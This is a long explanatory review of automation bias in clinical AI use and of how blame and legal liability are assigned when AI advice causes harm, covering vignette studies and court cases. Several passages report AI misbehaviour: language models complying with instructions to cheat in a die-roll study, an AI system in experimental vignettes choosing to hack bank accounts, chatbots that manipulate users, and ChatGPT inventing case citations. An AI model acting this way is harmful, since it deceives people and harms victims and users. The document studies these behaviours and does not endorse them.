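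The trial had no planted errors, so it does not show how well deciding first protects against wrong advice. Physicians in the second group pasted their answers into the model, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. If a model's opinion depends on the doctor's, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should not give the model the doctor's opinion, or the doctor the model's, until both are complete.

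### Explanations

A model's explanation of its diagnosis might help a doctor spot a mistake, or it might only make the mistake more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw either a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or its step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers did not add any errors to GPT-4's output.

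Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the radiologists' ability to evaluate the reasoning and catch errors. The figures for how often they followed the model do not fully support this:

| What the radiologist saw | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
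|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was right.) Radiologists were more willing to accept right answers when they saw the step-by-step argument than when they saw only the diagnosis, but they were no better at rejecting wrong ones. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases rather than 75%. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that allowed for this difference. But when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases in which GPT-4's help made the most difference.

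The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because doctors are routinely advised to consider several diagnoses to avoid hasty conclusions. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports more generally that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. In the hospital case, "recent surgery: none recorded" would help the doctor because she could see at once that it was false. A fluent paragraph on the symptoms of pneumonia would not help her, since every sentence in it might be true.

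### Stated uncertainty and the nudge trial

Showing people how confident a system is has had mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues found that a message giving the AI's confidence made no significant difference, and a review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists showing uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect. But *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence helped people rely on a system more when it was right and less when it was wrong. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." can make people less likely to accept wrong answers, depending on the wording.

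A warning can help people both reject wrong outputs and accept right ones only if it appears more often on the wrong ones. If it appears at random, it makes people more cautious about good and bad advice alike. A language model's token probabilities are not a reliable measure of whether its diagnosis is right, so a useful warning has to be based on something else.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group, which had earlier planted errors in advice to physicians, tested a warning from other models in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors. Everyone had access to the same recommendations, generated in advance, so skill in prompting could not affect the results. The treatment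 group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, which together made up the "nudge".

According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100%, and green at 100%.

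Physicians who saw the two cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the cues helped, but the benefit could be small or large. The score covered cases with right and wrong advice, so any harm from doubting good advice was smaller than the gain from rejecting bad advice. That balance might change in a clinic where errors are rare. Because the trial tested the cues together, we can't tell which of them mattered.

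The traffic light gave the physicians a second opinion from three models, which is more than a nudge. Planted errors may be unusually easy for those models to detect, because a model that would have diagnosed the case correctly may flag an error that a researcher inserted. But if the recommending model makes a mistake that models tend to share, all three may assign high confidence to it. A trial using the recommending model's natural errors would be a harder test.

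### Having to justify a decision

Another remedy is to tell people in advance that they will have to answer for their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors from automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But that experiment predates language models, and their fluent explanations could make a wrong decision easier to justify. Someone who has to give reasons for accepting an assistant's diagnosis of pneumonia can copy the assistant's reasons. It would be better to require them to name one fact from the patient's record that supports the diagnosis and one that counts against it.

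If a hospital asks doctors for written reasons only when they overrule an AI assistant, accepting its advice becomes the easier choice, whether the advice is good or bad. Asking for reasons in both cases avoids this but takes more time.

### Does automation bias excuse the user?

None of these remedies stops people from following wrong advice altogether. Someone who harms a patient by following it might therefore argue that the bias excuses her:

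1. A person deserves blame for a mistake only if others could reasonably expect her to avoid it.
2. Automation bias affects trained and experienced people, usually without their noticing it.
3. Most careful people in her position would have made the same mistake.
4. So nobody could reasonably expect her to avoid it, and she does not deserve blame.

The weak point in this argument is the step from what most people do to what we can expect of them. Most drivers on a road may exceed the speed limit, but each of them could slow down. Automation bias is also a tendency that people can sometimes resist. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people given a small bonus and immediate feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often as people without them, so some of those who accepted it could have done better. But even with both, people still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

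The opposing argument is that professionals must guard against weaknesses they know about. Surgical teams count swabs before closing a wound because people forget them, so a team that skipped the count could not excuse itself by saying that forgetting is human. Similarly, a doctor who knows that people defer to software should examine the patient before reading the software's diagnosis if she can reduce the danger that way. If she doesn't, she is at fault for skipping the precaution, even if accepting the diagnosis seemed natural at the time.

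This argument is sound, but it requires only that the doctor take reasonable precautions, not that she catch every error. If she forms her own opinion, compares the diagnosis with the record and is still misled, her profession can hardly require more. Both arguments therefore depend on whether she had a fair chance of catching the error. For that she needs time, training, independent information and the authority to refuse.

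### Time, training, information and authority

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper about the lessons of industrial disasters, describes a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot. It argues that if the chatbot recommends a medicine the patient must not take, people blame the nurse for failing to catch it. Suppose she has to approve 120 messages in an eight-hour shift, or one every four minutes, but a proper check takes ten minutes. She can properly check only 48. If six messages are dangerously wrong and she can't tell which ones to prioritize, she will properly check 2.4 of those six on average. However conscientious she is, she won't have time to check the rest properly. If the software flagged 30 messages that included five of the six errors, she could properly check all 30 in five hours. Her employer and the vendor have more influence than she does over how many errors get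 through.

People who check a model's output need training that matches the task. In Qazi's earlier trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores even though all of them had taken a course on AI. Knowledge of the subject may protect checkers better than such a course. In a small simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced training in radiology reduced the odds of automation bias by about 90%, though larger studies need to confirm this. If a hospital replaces specialists with junior staff because it expects the assistant to supply the expertise, the new checkers may be less able to catch the assistant's errors.

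The checker also needs information that does not come from the model. If the doctor reads only an AI-written summary that omits the knee operation, she may find no reason to suspect a clot, however carefully she reads. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. This deference is partly a bias and partly a reasonable response to having no other information.

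Finally, the nurse must be able to reject a message. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that the people an organisation holds accountable must have room for discretion as well as a reason to fear punishment. A nurse who needs a manager's approval to reject a message, and who loses pay if she falls behind, has reason to fear punishment but little discretion.

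A missing condition excuses someone only if it helps explain her mistake. If a doctor never opened the patient's notes and wouldn't have wanted a scan anyway, she can't use the closed scanner as an excuse. The doctor in the original hospital case seems to have met all four conditions. She could have ordered a scan, she knew the risks of surgery, the operation was in the record in front of her, and nobody made her accept the diagnosis. Automation bias may explain her mistake and make it more forgivable, but it doesn't remove her fault.

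### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The metaphor comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology instead.

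One case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Nothing in the control room directly showed the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". But the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and had directed workers to cut corners on valve tests to save money.

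The operators did make a serious mistake, but Elish argues that focusing on it hides the decisions of designers, managers and regulators, who had shaped what the operators could see and do. News coverage alone can't show that operators received more blame than they deserved. That also requires judging their conduct, which the four conditions help us do. At Three Mile Island, the operators had authority over the pumps but lacked accurate information about the water, so they had a partial excuse.

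The 2018 Uber crash is harder to classify because the driver's job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's analysis can still apply, since someone can be at fault and also receive blame that belongs to a company that relied on a person to stay alert while a machine drove. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found experimental evidence of a similar tendency outside news reports, with observers shifting responsibility onto the human member of a human-AI team.

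*Unsafe at any AUC* quotes Elish's remark that if an autopilot has not malfunctioned in a way its certification recognises, only the pilot can have malfunctioned. The remark also applies to language models. A vendor that discloses a 5% error rate can say that its assistant worked as described each time it was wrong, so if a doctor approved the output, the error will look like the doctor's.

### Whom does a nominal check protect?

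A check that catches few errors can still benefit the institution that requires it. Suppose an assistant would cause 100 serious injuries a year, and hurried reviewers prevent ten of them. If the vendor can blame the reviewers for the other 90, the check protects the vendor's reputation much more than it protects patients. It also gives the vendor less reason to improve the assistant.

Blaming the doctor who checked a model's output may not save a hospital any money, because in many legal systems hospitals must pay for their employees' negligence. A vendor that employs none of the reviewers benefits more from shifting blame to them. Managers may also introduce a useless check in good faith because they have never measured how many errors it catches. A simple test is to insert known errors, with safeguards that stop them from reaching patients, and count how many the reviewers find. If an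 institution advertises human review but refuses to run such a test, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the check is there to protect the institution.

### The case for keeping human review

A weak check may still be better than none. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation rejected at least 69% of its wrong answers. People also notice things that never reach the model, such as a patient who looks much sicker than his notes suggest. They can also stop using a system that keeps making the same mistake.

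Human review does not always improve accuracy, however. The dermatology physicians who used CORA would have answered more questions correctly by always following it. Reviewers who are much less accurate than a model may introduce more errors than they remove. Review could still be justified if they catch the most dangerous errors, but a hospital would have to show that they do.

A human check can also matter for reasons other than accuracy, because a patient who thinks his diagnosis is wrong needs someone who can listen to him, explain the decision and change it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls this contestability and treats it as part of meaningful human control. In the paper's account, such control also requires that the system respond to the relevant facts and to human reasons, and that a responsible person or institution understand it, so having a person in the loop is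 not enough. The paper is about managing crises with swarms of drones, and it gives people control over the mission's purpose, its limits and morally important classifications without requiring them to approve every drone's movement.

A hospital could follow the same principle by having its doctors decide in advance which diagnoses the assistant may never rule out without a test. For example, they could require a scan for any breathless patient who has recently had surgery, and the rule would apply however tired the treating doctor was. The doctors would still use their judgement, but when they had time to think.

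### Responsibility for designing the check

The more predictable automation bias is, the more it excuses a checker who had no fair chance to resist it, and the more it counts against whoever designed the check without allowing for it. Suppose a hospital expects 10,000 diagnoses a year from an assistant that gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. If doctors accept 35% of the wrong diagnoses, as CORA's users did when they had started with the right answer, they will miss 175 errors. Each doctor may reasonably believe that she is careful enough to catch the next error, but the hospital's managers can't reasonably believe that their doctors will catch all 500.

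The managers may also meet the control condition more fully than the doctor. They choose how many patients she sees, what appears on her screen and whether she can overrule the software, and they can test other arrangements before anyone is harmed. The vendor may have similar control over the screen and the warnings. If the managers or the vendor knew that doctors would miss many errors and could reasonably have prevented this, the doctor's approval is a poor defence, because her mistake was one of the risks they should have planned for.

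*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would go further and place responsibility entirely on the people who configure a system. That would excuse too much, because a doctor who had time to read the notes and didn't is still at fault, even if the hospital is too. A designer also isn't to blame for every error that gets through. If the hospital tested its check, compared it with practical alternatives and chose the safest one for patients, the remaining errors may be a reasonable risk.

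To tell these cases apart after an injury, investigators need to know what the checker had in front of her. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logs that record what an operator could see when approving a decision, as well as the decision itself. If the log records only that the doctor clicked "accept" on the diagnosis at 3:14, investigators can't tell from it whether the knee operation was on her screen or how many other patients were waiting.

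## Whom do people blame when advice from a model leads to harm?

Even if investigators establish who had a fair chance to catch an error, jurors and the public may assign blame differently. People who learn that a language model suggested "pneumonia" in the hospital case might blame the model, blame the doctor less than if she had made the mistake alone, or blame the hospital or the vendor more. Researchers usually study these reactions by having participants read short stories, called vignettes, and then rate the parties involved.

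The way an experiment measures blame limits what it can detect. If participants must divide 100% of the fault, assigning more to the company means assigning less to someone else. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system in cases such as a student copying a wrong answer. A ranking shows whom participants blame most but not how much they blame each party. Rating each party on a separate scale avoids both problems.

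### Blame for the system

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, studied decisions about whether to grant defendants bail. In the first of two experiments, 200 Americans each read about eight real defendants from Florida. An AI program advised the judge in four cases and a human did in the other four. The judge always followed the advice, and participants learned whether the defendant later committed another crime. They then rated the adviser on eight kinds of responsibility. In the second experiment, 194 people rated AI programs and human judges that made the decision themselves.

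In both experiments, participants gave AI programs and humans similar ratings for causing the outcome, for blame and for liability. Both received lower ratings for blame and liability than for the other kinds of responsibility. Participants considered humans more responsible for the task itself, meaning that humans had more authority, skill and duty to do it well. Because nobody rated the judges who followed the advice, the first experiment can't show whether blaming an AI adviser excuses the person who listens to it.

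In one experiment on generative AI, most participants didn't blame the system at all. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. Although 36% blamed the system in at least one case, participants assigned it no fault in three-quarters of their individual judgements. The proportion who blamed it ranged from about 10% for the weight-loss plan, probably the closest of the four to the hospital case, to 40% for the leaked manuscript.

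### Blame for the person who used the advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability. The researchers kept 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks.

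The results are easiest to understand when arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Dose given | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Participants rated the decision 1.22 points more reasonable when it followed the AI system's advice, whichever dose was given, and 0.68 points more reasonable when the dose was standard, whatever the system advised. They seem to have treated these as separate reasons for thinking the decision reasonable. They did not see following a computer's unusual advice as reckless, although some legal scholars had predicted they would.

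Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German doctors are a useful comparison because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in such cases. The Americans again rated doctors who had followed the advice higher, but by only 0.42 points for either dose. The average difference was about half a point among the German doctors and 0.2 points among the other German adults. The question was also worded differently this time, so the smaller effect in the United States doesn't necessarily mean that attitudes have changed.

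Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI, so they can't show whether agreeing with an AI system protects a doctor or disagreeing with one exposes her to more blame. A 2025 study in NEJM AI gives some evidence that disagreeing increases blame. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the more than 1,300 participants considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality more culpable if an AI system had found it. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, says that missing an abnormality the AI found could be worse for the radiologist than missing it without AI.

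AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less severely when they knew how often the system was wrong. This is reasonable if false alarms are common. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a brain bleed, and the system flags 18 of them and 98 of the other 980. Then 98 of its 116 warnings, or about 84%, are false. A juror who doesn't know this may assume the radiologist ignored a nearly certain diagnosis.

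In a 2026 follow-up, the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants thought the radiologist was at fault if he had read the scan only once, after seeing the system's warning, compared with 53% if he had read it twice. The second reading showed that he had taken more care, even though he still missed the bleed. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI system misses the abnormality, as the assistant did in the hospital case.

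These findings suggest that jurors would judge the hospital doctor less harshly for accepting the wrong diagnosis than for overruling a correct one. If doctors know this, they have a legal reason to follow the assistant even when they doubt it. But the experiments considered only cases that ended in harm, and a doctor who saves her patient by overruling a wrong diagnosis will not face a jury.

### Blame for the company

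Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used separate scales from 0 to 100, so participants could blame one party more without blaming another less. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. About 160 British and American participants read one of three versions:

| Version | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI system |
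|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User chooses the goal, system chooses the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| System chooses both | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the system more and the user less when the system chose the criminal method. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

Another experiment added the system's developer. In one version, the developer released the system despite knowing from tests that it could attack banks, and the user ordered the hacking. Participants gave the developer an average blame rating of 78, but blamed the user even more. In the other version, the developer had skipped the tests and the user had asked only for money. Adding the developer in this version significantly reduced blame for the user, even though she had also left the system unsupervised, which should have made her look worse. Blame for the AI system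 hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment, because it compares two experiments with different participants, and those in the second were about nine years older on average.

Together with an earlier experiment that Nguyen and colleagues describe, these results show that blame for the system, the person and the company can change independently:

| Change in the story | Blame for the system | Blame for the user | Blame for the company |
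|---|---|---|---|
| System chooses the method, with a developer in both versions | Rises | Falls | About the same |
| Story adds a developer who skipped safety tests | About the same | Falls | High |
| AI failure involves a moral violation (earlier experiment) | Rises | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise |

Blame for the system may also end up with someone other than the company. After participants had divided the fault, Nguyen and colleagues told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide it again without the system. One participant had first given it 15%:

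| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the system's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If the other three shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant's second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This participant blamed the company less when told to leave out the system. In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the system, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user. If everyone's share should grow in proportion to its original size, the victim or the user received too much in only 27% of these judgements. Which figure matters depends on whether companies should answer for everything their systems do, which an experiment can't settle. The experiment also can't rule out that some participants simply changed their minds, because it had no comparison group that divided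 the blame twice without being told to leave out the system.

People may be more likely to blame a company when they can see that it made a choice. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people about chatbot designs that manipulate users. Many held the company responsible, but participants more often blamed the model or the user when they hadn't noticed the manipulation or thought it normal. When a chatbot's reasoning was hidden, 13 participants blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user.

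### Does describing a model as an agent change blame?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that treating an AI system as an autonomous agent tempts people to blame the system, which could help companies escape blame. Timaite and Castelle argue that companies therefore have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents. This worry is plausible, but testing it requires separating what a system does from how people describe it. Carro and Lagnado changed the facts of the story by letting the system choose to hack. Participants reasonably put less blame on a user who had asked only for money than on one who had ordered a crime.

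In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked for money and a person decided to hack the banks. Participants' blame ratings averaged 94 for the person and 74 for an AI system that had made the same decision. So people blame an AI system less than a person, even when the system is described as making its own decisions.

Another experiment came closer to changing only the description. Its story replaced the single AI system with a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants' average blame ratings were 79 for the tool, 70 for the model and 28 for the user. The user's average had been 50 in the earlier story with a single system.

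The user had acted the same way in both cases. If the blame she deserves depends on what she did, knew and could control, 28 and 50 can't both be right. The difference may be partly due to different participants or to the more detailed account of how the system worked. But if describing the system in two parts caused the difference, a company could make its customers look less blameworthy just by explaining its product differently.

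Experiments like these show how people assign blame, but they don't show who deserves it. The participants in the bail experiments blamed AI programs about as much as humans, but that doesn't make the programs moral agents. The experiments can also help predict what a jury might do, although ratings of a short story don't necessarily predict a verdict. Jurors in a real trial hear witnesses and competing experts, discuss the case with one another and know that their decision will affect someone.

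Evidence is mixed on whether people who see AI systems as more like persons blame them more. Carro and Lagnado report a 2024 study in which perceiving a mind in an AI system increased blame for the system and reduced it for the human involved. But Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much planning or feeling people attributed to the AI systems they use and how much they faulted the system. The correlations were about 0.1 and could be due to chance. A better way to test whether the word "agent" affects blame would be to give everyone the same story but randomly call the system a "tool" or an "agent".

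### Do people feel less responsible when they delegate?

People who use AI systems may also judge themselves more leniently, and might then do things through a machine that they would not do themselves. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports paid 35 cents in total, and claiming ten sixes paid 60. Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it:

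| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results for those who did.

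The 15% figure is close to chance. The dial had seven settings, and only one counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit without explicitly telling the machine to lie. This fits the finding that people cheated more when they set a dial than when they wrote rules. But it doesn't explain why people who had to specify every false report still cheated more than those who reported the rolls themselves, a result the researchers hadn't expected.

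Whether people ask for cheating may depend less on using a machine than on being able to give vague instructions. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked the model to cheat more often than the human. In a similar experiment on tax, people on average told the model to declare 83% of their income and told humans to declare 85%.

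However, the models complied much more often than the humans did. When instructed to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98% of the time, while about half of the humans refused even though complying would have earned them more. Replacing an employee with a model can therefore increase dishonesty even if the person giving the instructions feels just as responsible as before, because it removes someone who might have refused.

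These results don't directly measure how responsible participants felt. Participants also answered questions about their moral emotions, but the researchers found no clear pattern. Those who set the dial to profit may have felt less responsible for the false reports, or just as responsible but less worried about looking dishonest. Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people less selfish in a game where players must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

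The dial experiment has a close parallel in the hospital. A manager who would never order staff to discharge patients before their scans might tell an agent system to free up twenty beds by morning. She may feel less responsible for the early discharges because she didn't ask for them, but she could have foreseen that the system might achieve her goal that way.

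## How do courts and legislatures assign liability?

The patient in the hospital case can't collect damages from the diagnostic assistant, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. He can sue the doctor, the hospital, the vendor or the developer, usually on one of three grounds. In negligence, he must show that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and injured him as a result. In product liability, he must show that a defective product injured him, and in many legal systems the manufacturer then has to pay even if it was careful. Vicarious liability makes an employer, such as the hospital, pay for an employee's negligence at work. None of these grounds requires the assistant to be an agent, because negligence concerns how people built, chose or used it, product liability concerns its condition, and the agent in vicarious liability is the doctor.

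American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the vendor could display recent operations beside every diagnosis for £50,000 a year, and this would prevent two serious injuries a year, each costing £200,000. Leaving out the display would be negligent, because it would prevent £400,000 in losses a year. If the display cost £1 million a year, leaving it out would not be negligent under this test. Judges rarely do the calculation, but the formula shows which evidence matters: how often the assistant fails, what those failures cost, and what the vendor could have done to prevent them.

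### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the website's chatbot displayed an answer inviting customers who had already travelled to claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

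The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia. Its member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

| What Moffatt had to show | Why Rivers accepted it |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It was selling a service to a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy |
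| It made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers summarized the airline's argument as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

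The airline's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been an agent, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their human representatives tell customers at work. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages. (Two of his sums are $10 out, both in the airline's favour. By his own figures for each flight, the damages should have been $670.88.)

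The case is a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada didn't produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Air Canada also didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision doesn't establish whether it was a language model. Moffatt consulted it before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rivers did not say how much testing would have counted as reasonable care, and a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a stronger defence on the third element.

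### California's ban on one defence

California has since barred the argument that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. Under the California Legislature's *AB 316*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law defines AI as machine-based systems, with varying levels of autonomy, that infer from their input how to generate outputs. This includes both chatbots and agent systems.

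The statute does not affect other defences. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. If the hospital patient sued the vendor in California, the vendor could not argue in its defence that the assistant reached its diagnosis without human direction. But it could argue that the clot had already damaged his heart before he arrived, that thorough testing had given no sign of this weakness, or that the doctor was at fault for ignoring the knee operation.

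The vendor could save money by shifting blame to the doctor. California juries can divide fault by percentage, and each defendant normally pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If those damages were $100,000 and the jury put 30% of the fault on the vendor, the vendor would owe $30,000 of that amount. The patient could still collect all his medical costs and lost earnings from either defendant.

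California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but it creates no new duty, so a plaintiff must still prove negligence or some other ground for the claim. California law already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, as an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee points out, and it had no rule excusing them because a machine had worked unattended. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the prohibition as narrow, but it overstates the law's effect when it suggests that accountability shifts to those who built, modified or deployed the system.

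That may be why the bill passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) despite earlier opposition from the technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce. A week before the vote, Senate amendments had clarified which defences remained available. The statute may matter most in jury trials, since some mock jurors assign part of the fault to an AI system when a lawyer's question allows it.

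California has abolished the defence that an AI system acted by itself, but a defendant may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. If courts accept that argument too readily, it will replace the abolished defence. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that courts should not treat a harm as unforeseeable just because the path that led to it was new, complex or obscure. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it, as is also true for moral responsibility. The article's argument is less persuasive when an agent system does something outside its task that no test had suggested.

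### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Courts expect much more of lawyers than of Moffatt, who did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the rest of the website. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research on a personal injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

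In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel wrote that there was nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules make lawyers gatekeepers for the accuracy of what they file. The main one, Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, makes lawyers answerable for the legal claims in documents they sign. A lawyer who cites a case without reading it breaks this rule, whether the case came from a chatbot, a trainee or a textbook.

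In the first *Ayinde* ruling, an English judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, found five fictitious cases in a claim against a London council. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that he referred the lawyers to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, even though he was unable to find that AI was to blame.

A month later, in the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two more senior judges considered that case and another involving false citations. They decided not to start contempt proceedings against the two lawyers. But according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), they said that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI, and that courts would ask in future cases whether they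 had. This places part of the responsibility on those who organise the work, much as hospital managers share responsibility when their doctors have no time to carry out a check.

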